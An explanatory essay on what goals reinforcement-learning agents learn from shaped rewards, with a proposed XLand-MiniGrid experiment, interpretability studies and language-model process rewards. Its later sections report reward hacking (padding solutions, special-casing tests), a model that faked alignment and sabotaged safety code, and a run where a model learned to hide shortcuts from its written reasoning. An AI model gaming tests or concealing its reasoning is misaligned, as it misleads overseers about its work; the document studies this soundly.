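*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a simpler version on a flat grid, with rules that turn objects into new ones. For example, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square may replace both with a red circle. Other rules transform an object as soon as the agent picks it up. The agent has separate actions for moving, picking up and putting down, and it can carry one object at a time. The goals include holding an object, being next to it and placing it next to another, but here too, none requires only that an object exist.

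By default, the agent doesn't know the goal or the rules and has to work them out over repeated attempts at the same task. Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on three types of goal: holding an object, being next to one, and putting two objects side by side. The agents did much worse when tested on other types, such as standing on an object or moving one to a particular square, even in the simplest set of tasks. In another experiment, they gave an agent the goal and rules for 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It could solve the simple tasks, though not in the best way, but scored close to zero on the hardest fifth.

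These experiments measured reward, not which relation an agent mistook for its goal. Later work with the same software has also concentrated on performance. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses AI models to write reward machines, which divide a task into stages with a reward for each, and evaluates agents on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Rewarding each stage is close to the problem of shaping, but the evaluation tests how well the method adapts to different tasks. Brown and Young's preference tests, described earlier, come closer to measuring what an agent wants, but they compare objects rather than relations to one object.

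### An experiment with three rewards

XLand-MiniGrid would suit a direct comparison. A white star could stand for a diamond and a black hexagon for a lump of carbon. Most training rooms contain one lump and no diamond. When the agent picks up the lump, a built-in rule turns it into a diamond in the agent's pocket. The diamond starts to exist in the same step that the agent starts to have it and be near it.

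Three groups of agents train in these rooms. Agents in the first group receive a reward of 1 at every step when they are near a diamond, those in the second when they hold one, and those in the third when there are more diamonds than at the start. Episodes last twelve steps, and the experimenter disables the put-down action. In the carbon rooms, all three groups receive identical rewards for identical behaviour.

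A small share of training rooms are choice rooms. A diamond bolted to the floor is two steps to one side of the agent, with a grey square beside it to show that it can't be taken. Along another corridor is a loose diamond, which the agent can reach in five steps and pick up on the sixth. A third corridor leads to a lever, which the agent can pull on its sixth step to make a diamond in a sealed vault. These are the rewards over twelve steps:

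| What the agent does | Reward for nearness | Reward for possession | Reward for existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by the bolted diamond | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the loose diamond | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Pulls the lever | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each reward favours a different corridor. Unlike the earlier test room with the lever, this room tells the relations apart no matter which one is the true goal and which is the proxy.

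The experimenter would vary the share of choice rooms, say from 0.01% to 10%, and test every agent in choice rooms with new layouts. The main result would be the smallest share at which most agents in a group choose the option their own reward favours. At very low shares, the agents' behaviour would show what they learn when the reward hardly distinguishes the relations.

| Result | What it would favour |
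|---|---|
| With few choice rooms, all groups mostly stop at the bolted diamond | Nearness is the easiest relation to learn, as Byrnes's argument about immediate feedback suggests |
| With few choice rooms, all groups mostly take the loose diamond | Agents readily learn to acquire things, as Turner expected |
| The existence group needs a much larger share than the others | Even a correct reward for existence is hard to learn from |
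| Every group learns its own relation at about the same low share | The designer's choice of reward matters more than the network's own tendencies |

In the choice room, an agent rewarded for nearness loses only 3 out of 11 if it takes the loose diamond, whereas an agent rewarded for possession loses all 7 if it stops at the bolted one. If the relations were equally easy to learn, the nearness group should therefore need more choice rooms to give up possession than the possession group needs to give up nearness. If it needed fewer, that would be strong evidence of a bias towards nearness.

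Two other explanations would need checking. Agents pick something up in every carbon room, so they might take the loose diamond out of habit. Repeating the experiment with the mechanical arm, which removes the need to pick anything up, would show how much habit matters. Agents in the existence group might also fail because they never discover what the lever does. Starting some choice-room episodes beside the lever, for all three groups, would give every agent a chance to find out.

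Another experiment could test Turner's claim that agents acquire several diamond shards at once. The experimenter could place a trained agent beside a bolted diamond, between the vault lever and a dummy lever, so that the agent could pull either without leaving the diamond. An agent that wants only nearness has no reason to prefer the vault lever. If agents rewarded for nearness regularly chose it over the dummy, they would have learned something about production as well. Wentworth doubted that an approach reward could teach this.

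The experiment would require some changes to the software, including a goal that counts diamonds and a lever that works at a distance, but little computing. Four shares of choice rooms, three rewards and 200 runs of each combination would make 2,400 runs. Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on simple tasks at nearly a million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a run of 200 million steps would take about three and a half minutes, and all 2,400 runs about 140 hours.

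The experimenter should begin with random training, because a regret-based method changes the share of choice rooms that the agent plays. Repeating the runs with a regret-based method would then show whether it helps all three groups equally. It might help the existence group least, because if an agent has never pulled the lever, its regret for leaving the lever alone would appear to be zero.

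## Evidence from inside trained networks

Two trained robots can both walk to a diamond and pick it up every time, but do so for different reasons. One network may compute how far away the diamond is and choose the move that shortens the distance, while the other computes whether the diamond will end up in the gripper. In the minimal network from the diamond debate, reading three weights is enough to tell the two apart. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese has 3.5 million unlabeled weights. Researchers can still search a network like this for quantities such as distance and test whether it uses them.

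### Reading a feature and changing it

When a network processes an observation, each of its units produces a number called an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. If h is the list of activations, a probe for "the robot holds a diamond" computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns the result into a probability. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples with known answers. If the probe is also accurate in new rooms, the activations contain the information.

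Even if a probe can read "holding" from the activations, the network may not use that information. A camera image of a diamond in the gripper will leave traces in the activations whether or not the robot's choices depend on them. In the training room with the mechanical arm, the robot holds a diamond whenever it is near one, so a "holding" probe fitted there might detect nearness instead. To test whether the feature drives action, a researcher shifts the activations in the direction w, as if the robot held a diamond, and watches whether its behaviour changes.

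In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. When they changed the instruction in familiar simulated scenes to name a different object within reach, the models still went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two models the researchers probed, a linear probe could identify the newly named object from the activations almost perfectly.

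*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that networks don't encode goals directly. Its experiment trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This counts against reading goals from weights across many networks, but probes usually read the activations of a single network, and researchers can check the probes' results with an intervention.

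### Where the mouse registers the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. The researchers collected 5,239 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

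Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the walls make it irrelevant to the best route. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, though leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. They conclude that the mouse has several goals that depend on context, as shard theory would predict. Distance affects whether the mouse goes for the cheese, but this doesn't show that the mouse wants to be near it.

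About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

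Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each move along the direct path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the mouse's usual route to the corner.

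All these edits change where the network registers cheese. A mouse that wants to be near cheese and one that wants to have it would both go after the phantom cheese, so the edits can't show which one the mouse wants.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which fits the finding that the critic's value estimates don't depend on the coin. If so, that agent can't be trying to be near the coin, have it or make it exist.

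### Boxes, targets and the agent's own path

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. The game separates the agent's relation to a box from the box's relation to its target. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that received 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off, 10 for finishing and −0.1 per step, with no reward for being beside a box.

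In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a similar agent's network for two features of each square on the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either feature could also have the value "never". Probes that read the network's 32 activations for a single square predicted these features far more accurately than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the agent's future path.

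The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with the same choice for a box. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and edited the first square of the long route to point along it. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent solved the level by taking the long route itself in 90% to 99% of the agent levels, and by moving the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random edits of similar size worked in about 30% of the agent levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

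The results were more mixed on difficult levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual moves. Their probe for box directions scored 86 out of 100 for prediction, and edits based on it redirected the box in 49% of cases. Their probe for the agent's own direction scored 72, but edits based on it had the intended effect in only 7% of cases. When they counted a case as a success if any of the alternative directions worked, the rates were 82.5% for the box and still only 20.7% for the agent.

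Part of this weakness came from the earlier probes, which also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual channels that stored the planned moves and edited those instead, which raised the success rate to 86% for boxes and 53% for the agent. The agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, which also lowers their success rate.

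The boxes' paths therefore affect this network's behaviour more than the agent's own path does. We would expect this if the agent wanted boxes on targets and approached them only as a means, but any good Sokoban player has to plan where the boxes will go. Learning what a shaping reward does to these features would require training a second agent with a bonus for approaching boxes and comparing the two.

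The network also seems to evaluate plans differently from the reward function. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step, but the channels that store its plan don't give a longer path a lower value. The network builds paths outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time, and shorter paths usually win because they join up first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A reward can therefore produce a behaviour without the network representing the rewarded quantity as good or bad. A bonus for approaching diamonds might similarly teach a robot to walk briskly to them without teaching it to value being near them.

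### Approaching and grasping

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for something close to nearness and possession in the robot model OpenVLA. The researchers recorded 50 successful episodes in which the model moved a bowl to a plate. They trained probes for whether the robot should move towards the bowl and whether it had grasped it. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most of the model's 33 layers.

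These results are weaker than they look. Lu and colleagues removed only statements that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. The robot also no longer needs to approach the bowl after grasping it, so a probe could predict one fact from the other. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had too little variety. They made no interventions, and OpenVLA learned from demonstrations, so the study can't show what a reward teaches.

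Later work can change which object a robot picks up. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three ways to make a robot pick up an apple when its instruction is to pick up a banana. The researcher can edit the features for what the target is, where the robot sees it, or where the model internally places it. In each case the robot should still pick something up. The diamond question would require an edit that makes the robot stop beside the banana instead of picking it up.

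### Ranking the goals from behaviour

A behavioural score could complement this internal evidence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a candidate goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice between n options, the score is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

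where a is the option the agent chooses. The model agent π_β chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value under the candidate goal and β sets how reliably the model agent picks the best one. A mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, when the alternative is to go away from it, scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69.

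The measure could rank the relations in the proposed choice room with three corridors. Suppose a robot goes to the bolted diamond 80% of the time and to the loose diamond and the lever 10% each. With the rewards given earlier for that room, and with the choice of corridor treated as one decision, nearness scores 0.32. Possession and existence each score 0.15, but only because the measure also counts goals that an agent works against, and the robot avoids these two more than chance would predict. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a sign correction, which makes both scores −0.15.

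In the carbon rooms, where the three rewards are identical, all three goals would score the same. The room with the mechanical arm is more misleading, because the robot's moves there affect possession only by bringing it near the diamond. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent affects one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one, provided that the score allows any way of valuing each variable. A robot that wanted only possession would therefore score at least as high for nearness as for possession.

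### What a direct test would measure

No study seems to have separated nearness, possession and existence as learned goals inside a network. The agents from the proposed experiment with three rewards would be good subjects. The researcher would first fit probes in rooms where the relations come apart, such as those with a bolted diamond or a sealed vault, and could then edit one feature at a time:

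| Feature switched on | Situation | Result suggesting that the agent wants this relation |
|---|---|---|
| "Near a diamond" | The robot is still several steps away | It stops walking and stays there |
| "Holding a diamond" | It stands beside a loose diamond with an empty gripper | It no longer picks the diamond up |
| "This lever makes a diamond" | It stands beside a dummy lever | It pulls the lever |

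If the robot stops early after the edit and closes its gripper on empty air, it was using nearness as a cue for grasping, so it probably wants possession. If it pulls the dummy lever, it may want diamonds to exist, or it may expect to collect the new one. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to repeat the test with a lever that fills a sealed vault with diamonds.

Random edits of the same size would show how often any disturbance has these effects. The researcher should also measure the robot's actions as well as its critic's estimates, because the agent's actions in CoinRun did not match its critic's estimates.

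To find out what shaping does, the researcher would repeat the edits on copies of the same agent before and after training with each reward. Jiang and colleagues made a related comparison of their models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on robot tasks. The named object could still be read from the activations, but the activations came to depend more on the scene and less on the object. A bonus for approach might likewise leave "holding" readable while reducing its influence on action. If switching on "near" stopped the robot in 20% of trials before the bonus and 60% afterwards, while "holding" lost its effect, that would be direct evidence that the bonus had shifted the learned goal towards nearness.

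## Partial credit and task success in language models

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming raises the same question about language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy chooses each token based on the question and what it has written so far. A model rewarded for solving problems might learn to produce a correct answer, to write things that seem closer to one, or to get a good grade. In training, the same text usually does all three.

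In a language model, written work that gets closer to a correct answer resembles being near a diamond, and a correct answer resembles a diamond that exists. A good grade is more like a diamond in view of the camera used to count diamonds. Having the diamond has no clear counterpart, because a model that writes a correct answer makes it exist and has it in the same act.

### Rewards for single steps

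Many designers supplement the reward for success with a process reward model, a second network that scores each reasoning step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model trained with PPO.

To teach the second network what a good step is, they had another language model finish the solution eight times from that step. If any of the eight attempts reached the right answer, they labelled the step correct. The score therefore estimates whether the answer is still within reach, which an empty step hardly changes. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward was

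R = 5c + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K

where c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and s₁ to s_K are the scores of the K steps.

The model learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote five sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then steps made of a single word or an emoji, such as "ready" and "nothing", that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps add more to the return than a correct answer does, and the model's return was 146.42.

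| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Success only | 30.58% |
| Success and step scores | 11.16% |
| Success and step scores, with both remedies below | 31.44% |

The third figure comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell badly in later ones. This model is like the robot that loitered beside a diamond. It earned reward for every step at which the answer was supposedly still reachable, and finishing would have ended that reward. The reward was misspecified, so the padding alone doesn't show what the model would pursue under a different reward.

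### Bounding the scores

Gao and colleagues' first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so extra steps can't raise the total. Their second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the last step gets no process reward and the one before it keeps its full score. The rewards then add up to the first step's score.

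Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model then inserts ten more after the first:

| How the step scores count | Three steps | With ten easy steps scoring 0.9 | With ten empty steps scoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Worst step only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

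Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order. Summed over an episode, potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't choose. Delta's sum is the score of the first step, so a model can raise it by choosing a different opening. Suppose a cautious opening scores 0.95, while a bolder one scores 0.6 but raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the bolder opening gains 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in expected success reward but loses 0.35 in step reward, so the cautious one gets more reward overall. Delta limits how much reward a model can get by padding its solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

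With both remedies, step scores helped slightly. Compared with training on success alone, they raised accuracy on MATH for five of six models and lowered it for the sixth, and every change was less than one percentage point. The remedies helped mostly by undoing the damage from the raw scores.

*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring a solution by its worst step instead of summing the scores of all its steps. With summed scores, the model wrote more steps that announced some thinking and fewer that attempted the solution, because the scorer rated the announcements higher. Other ways of combining the scores could also be exploited. One scheme penalized longer solutions, and the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step. In other cases it replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday."

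*ScalePRM* (2025) reports opposite behaviours under two similar rewards. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many small steps, so that correct steps formed a larger share of the total. When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. The models changed how they divided their solutions when only the scoring formula changed. A model that wanted to produce written progress would have had no reason to do this.

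*Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives stronger evidence of the same kind. Its models, trained on feedback from process reward models, reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stopped improving. About 43% of the gain in score came from style. One reward model led to elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another to very short text that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing. Both were supposed to measure correct reasoning, so the difference probably came from what each one mistakenly rewarded.

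### Rewarding progress

A designer can instead reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) estimate how often a separate language model, the prover, would reach the right answer if it continued from before the step and from after it. If the prover's success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the step earns 0.2 times a weight, on top of credit for the final outcome.

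A model rewarded for the prover's success rate itself, rather than the change in that rate, learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover that solves a problem 60% of the time will still solve it about 60% of the time after the problem is restated, so the restatement earns about 0.6 when the reward is the success rate and almost nothing when the reward is the change. The model could have earned more by solving the problem, but it never learned to do so.

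The prover must also be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can recover from any step and a very weak one can't use a good step, so almost no progress is measured with either. With a suitable prover, models of 2 and 9 billion parameters became over 7% more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. These tests measured whether final answers were correct, so they are good evidence that rewards for progress can teach a model to solve problems.

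Setlur and colleagues take the idea from potential functions, but their method lacks the guarantee. In potential-based shaping, a step's return includes all the later shaping rewards, so the sum cancels. In their method, each step gets credit only for its own progress. Suppose a step raises the prover's chance of success from 50% to 70% but lowers the model's own from 30% to 25%. With a weight of 1, the step gets −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15 more credit than usual, so training reinforces it.

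Full shaping would also count the change in potential after this step. The potential ends at 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that later change averages 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45. This brings the step's shaping total to −0.25, below the usual 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so training would discourage the step. Because their method leaves out the later change, Setlur and colleagues' theorem requires that the steps that are good for the prover not differ too much from those that are good for the model. Leaving it out also gives the model credit for a promising step even when the rest of its solution fails, which helps it explore.

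Several papers from 2026 use the original theorem, and some acknowledge that it does not fully cover their methods. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, tests whether the model would answer correctly at one point in its reasoning and again after using a tool, then rewards the difference. But it applies this reward to whole responses and compares them within a group, so it calls the theorem a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the complete method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the theorem as an ideal. Its potential would rise while a proof was free of errors and collapse at the first error, but computing it exactly would require knowing the true chance of success from every point. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on the length of each passage of reasoning, so the shaping rewards cancel exactly only if the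 return uses the same discounts.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its potential is a bonus for good thinking that starts at zero when the model has only the question, so the shaping rewards over a whole response add up to the bonus for the finished response. Grześ warned about this leftover in episodes that end with a nonzero potential. If the bonus is large enough compared with the reward for a correct answer, a wrong answer with impressive thinking can get more total reward than a correct answer with weaker thinking.

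### The same shortcut, with and without permission

A programming task often rewards the model when its program passes a set of tests. The model can pass by writing a working program or by gaming the tests. Researchers call the latter "reward hacking", a general term for earning reward through a flaw in how the designer measures success.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic taught a model about such shortcuts, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training where the shortcuts worked. For example, the model could end the program early with a code that signals success. It learned to take the shortcuts and also began to misbehave where there was no test to pass. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials on one task, tried to sabotage code for safety research.

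The researchers repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still took shortcuts more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Both training runs rewarded the same behaviour, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

The policy-gradient formula allows for this, because the update depends on how the network produced its action, and the prompt is part of the network's input. A model that cheats against its instructions may be drawing on what it has learned about dishonest characters, and the reward strengthens that tendency. If the instructions permit the same shortcut, the model can take it out of obedience. Similarly, if a robot understood the instruction "for this exercise, stand by the diamond", a reward for standing there might strengthen obedience more than a desire to be near diamonds.

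The experiment doesn't show that permission taught the model to want working programs, since it kept cheating on the tests. The improvement may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model might behave well in ordinary evaluations but badly when the trigger is present.

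### Right answers that taught the wrong lesson

In Anthropic's study, the grader rewarded cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that test-gaming can increase even when every answer in the training data is honest.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so a model can pass everything only by special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes the test and returns the answer it expects. These problems are distinguishing levels for wanting a correct program and wanting to pass. The training had three stages:

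1. The model attempted each problem ten times, under a prompt that encouraged it to game the tests.
2. The researchers kept only honest solutions, which left 146 examples. A second language model checked them, and the researchers removed two or three special-cased programs that it had missed.
3. They removed the encouraging prompt and trained the model to reproduce the examples, including the reasoning before each program.

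After training on examples whose programs were honest, the model gamed tests more often on new problems of the same kind, even without encouragement. The likely cause is the reasoning in those examples. Azarbal and colleagues found that 50% of them mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

They also trained other models on the same examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o gamed the tests more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed them before, did so less. All the models still gamed the tests more than they did after training that kept the original prompt. The effect therefore depends on how often a model gamed the tests before training. If a model already thinks about cheating, the examples' honest endings may teach it more than their suspicious reasoning does.

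This was imitation of selected examples rather than reinforcement learning, but the two are closely related. A policy-gradient update that gives honest solutions an advantage of 1 and all others an advantage of 0 would also make the model more likely to reproduce the honest solutions, including their reasoning.

Turner took the result as support for his view of the diamond robot, which is that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. A commenter on the study pointed out that this combines two claims. The first is that training on a solution makes its written reasoning more likely, which is clearly true. The second is that training strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced the text. This needn't happen, because the update makes whatever change to the network most easily raises the probability of the same tokens. The experiment supports the first claim,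 but only the second would apply to a robot that walks to a diamond, because it leaves no written reasoning to imitate. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have helped to separate the claims, and another commenter guessed that the effect would then mostly vanish.

Azarbal uses the same effect in the other direction. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then reinforces them under a more tolerant prompt. This is meant to make the model behave well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour.

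### A penalty that reached the reasoning

One remedy for correct answers reached by bad reasoning is to judge the reasoning as well. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) recommends this for science questions, where models sometimes guess an answer and check that it fits instead of deriving it. A reward based only on the final answer treats both methods equally and always favors guessing over giving up. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models guess, since it includes no training experiment.

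*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a danger in this remedy that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could learn to stop taking shortcuts or only to stop writing about them.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

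If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the decline in shortcuts the model mentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what its graders accepted. The affected run was also small and not part of any released model.

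The result fits Byrnes's prediction that an AI would learn not to get caught before it learned not to mislead. As with the simulated hand that fooled its judges, the training signal depended on how the thing that mattered appeared, and the learner could change that appearance.

### Where the comparison with diamonds holds

Step scores fail in the same way as a reward for being near an object. In both cases, rewarding changes in the step score or distance removes most of the incentive behind this failure. Experiments with language models also show that two training runs can reward the same behaviour but teach different things. Turner and Wentworth could only argue about this possibility.

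The comparison between robots and language models is weaker on which relation is easiest to learn. Byrnes's reasoning implies that a robot should learn nearness first, because it can see nearness directly. A language model is trained on text about correct programs, programs that merely pass tests and people who cheat in examinations before it receives its first reward. It doesn't need rewards to learn these concepts, so the rewards mostly affect which of them guides its behaviour.

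Knowing what a grader accepts is also different from pursuing it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured the two separately in models trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on understanding the grader, at 0.82, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for three models without instruction training. But its rate of exploiting the grader, 0.48, was within the range of those three models and below the other instruction-trained models. The paper suggests that Llama's safety training partly suppressed the exploitation.

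The largest difference is that a designer can tell a language model which goal they mean. XLand agents could also follow such instructions, but only after training on a huge number of goals stated in a fixed format. A language model can understand "write a program that works, even if it fails a faulty test" without being trained on that sentence. A careless instruction can cause trouble in the same way as a careless reward, since "make all the tests pass" makes a good grade the goal when the designer wants a working program.

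Instructions also make it easier to find out what a step reward has taught a model. An experimenter could stop training a model that pads its solutions and tell it that only the final answer counts. If it then wrote short solutions, it had learned to pad when it expected credit for steps. If it kept adding empty steps, its padding no longer depended on the grade it expected, much as a robot might keep standing beside diamonds after being told to make more of them.
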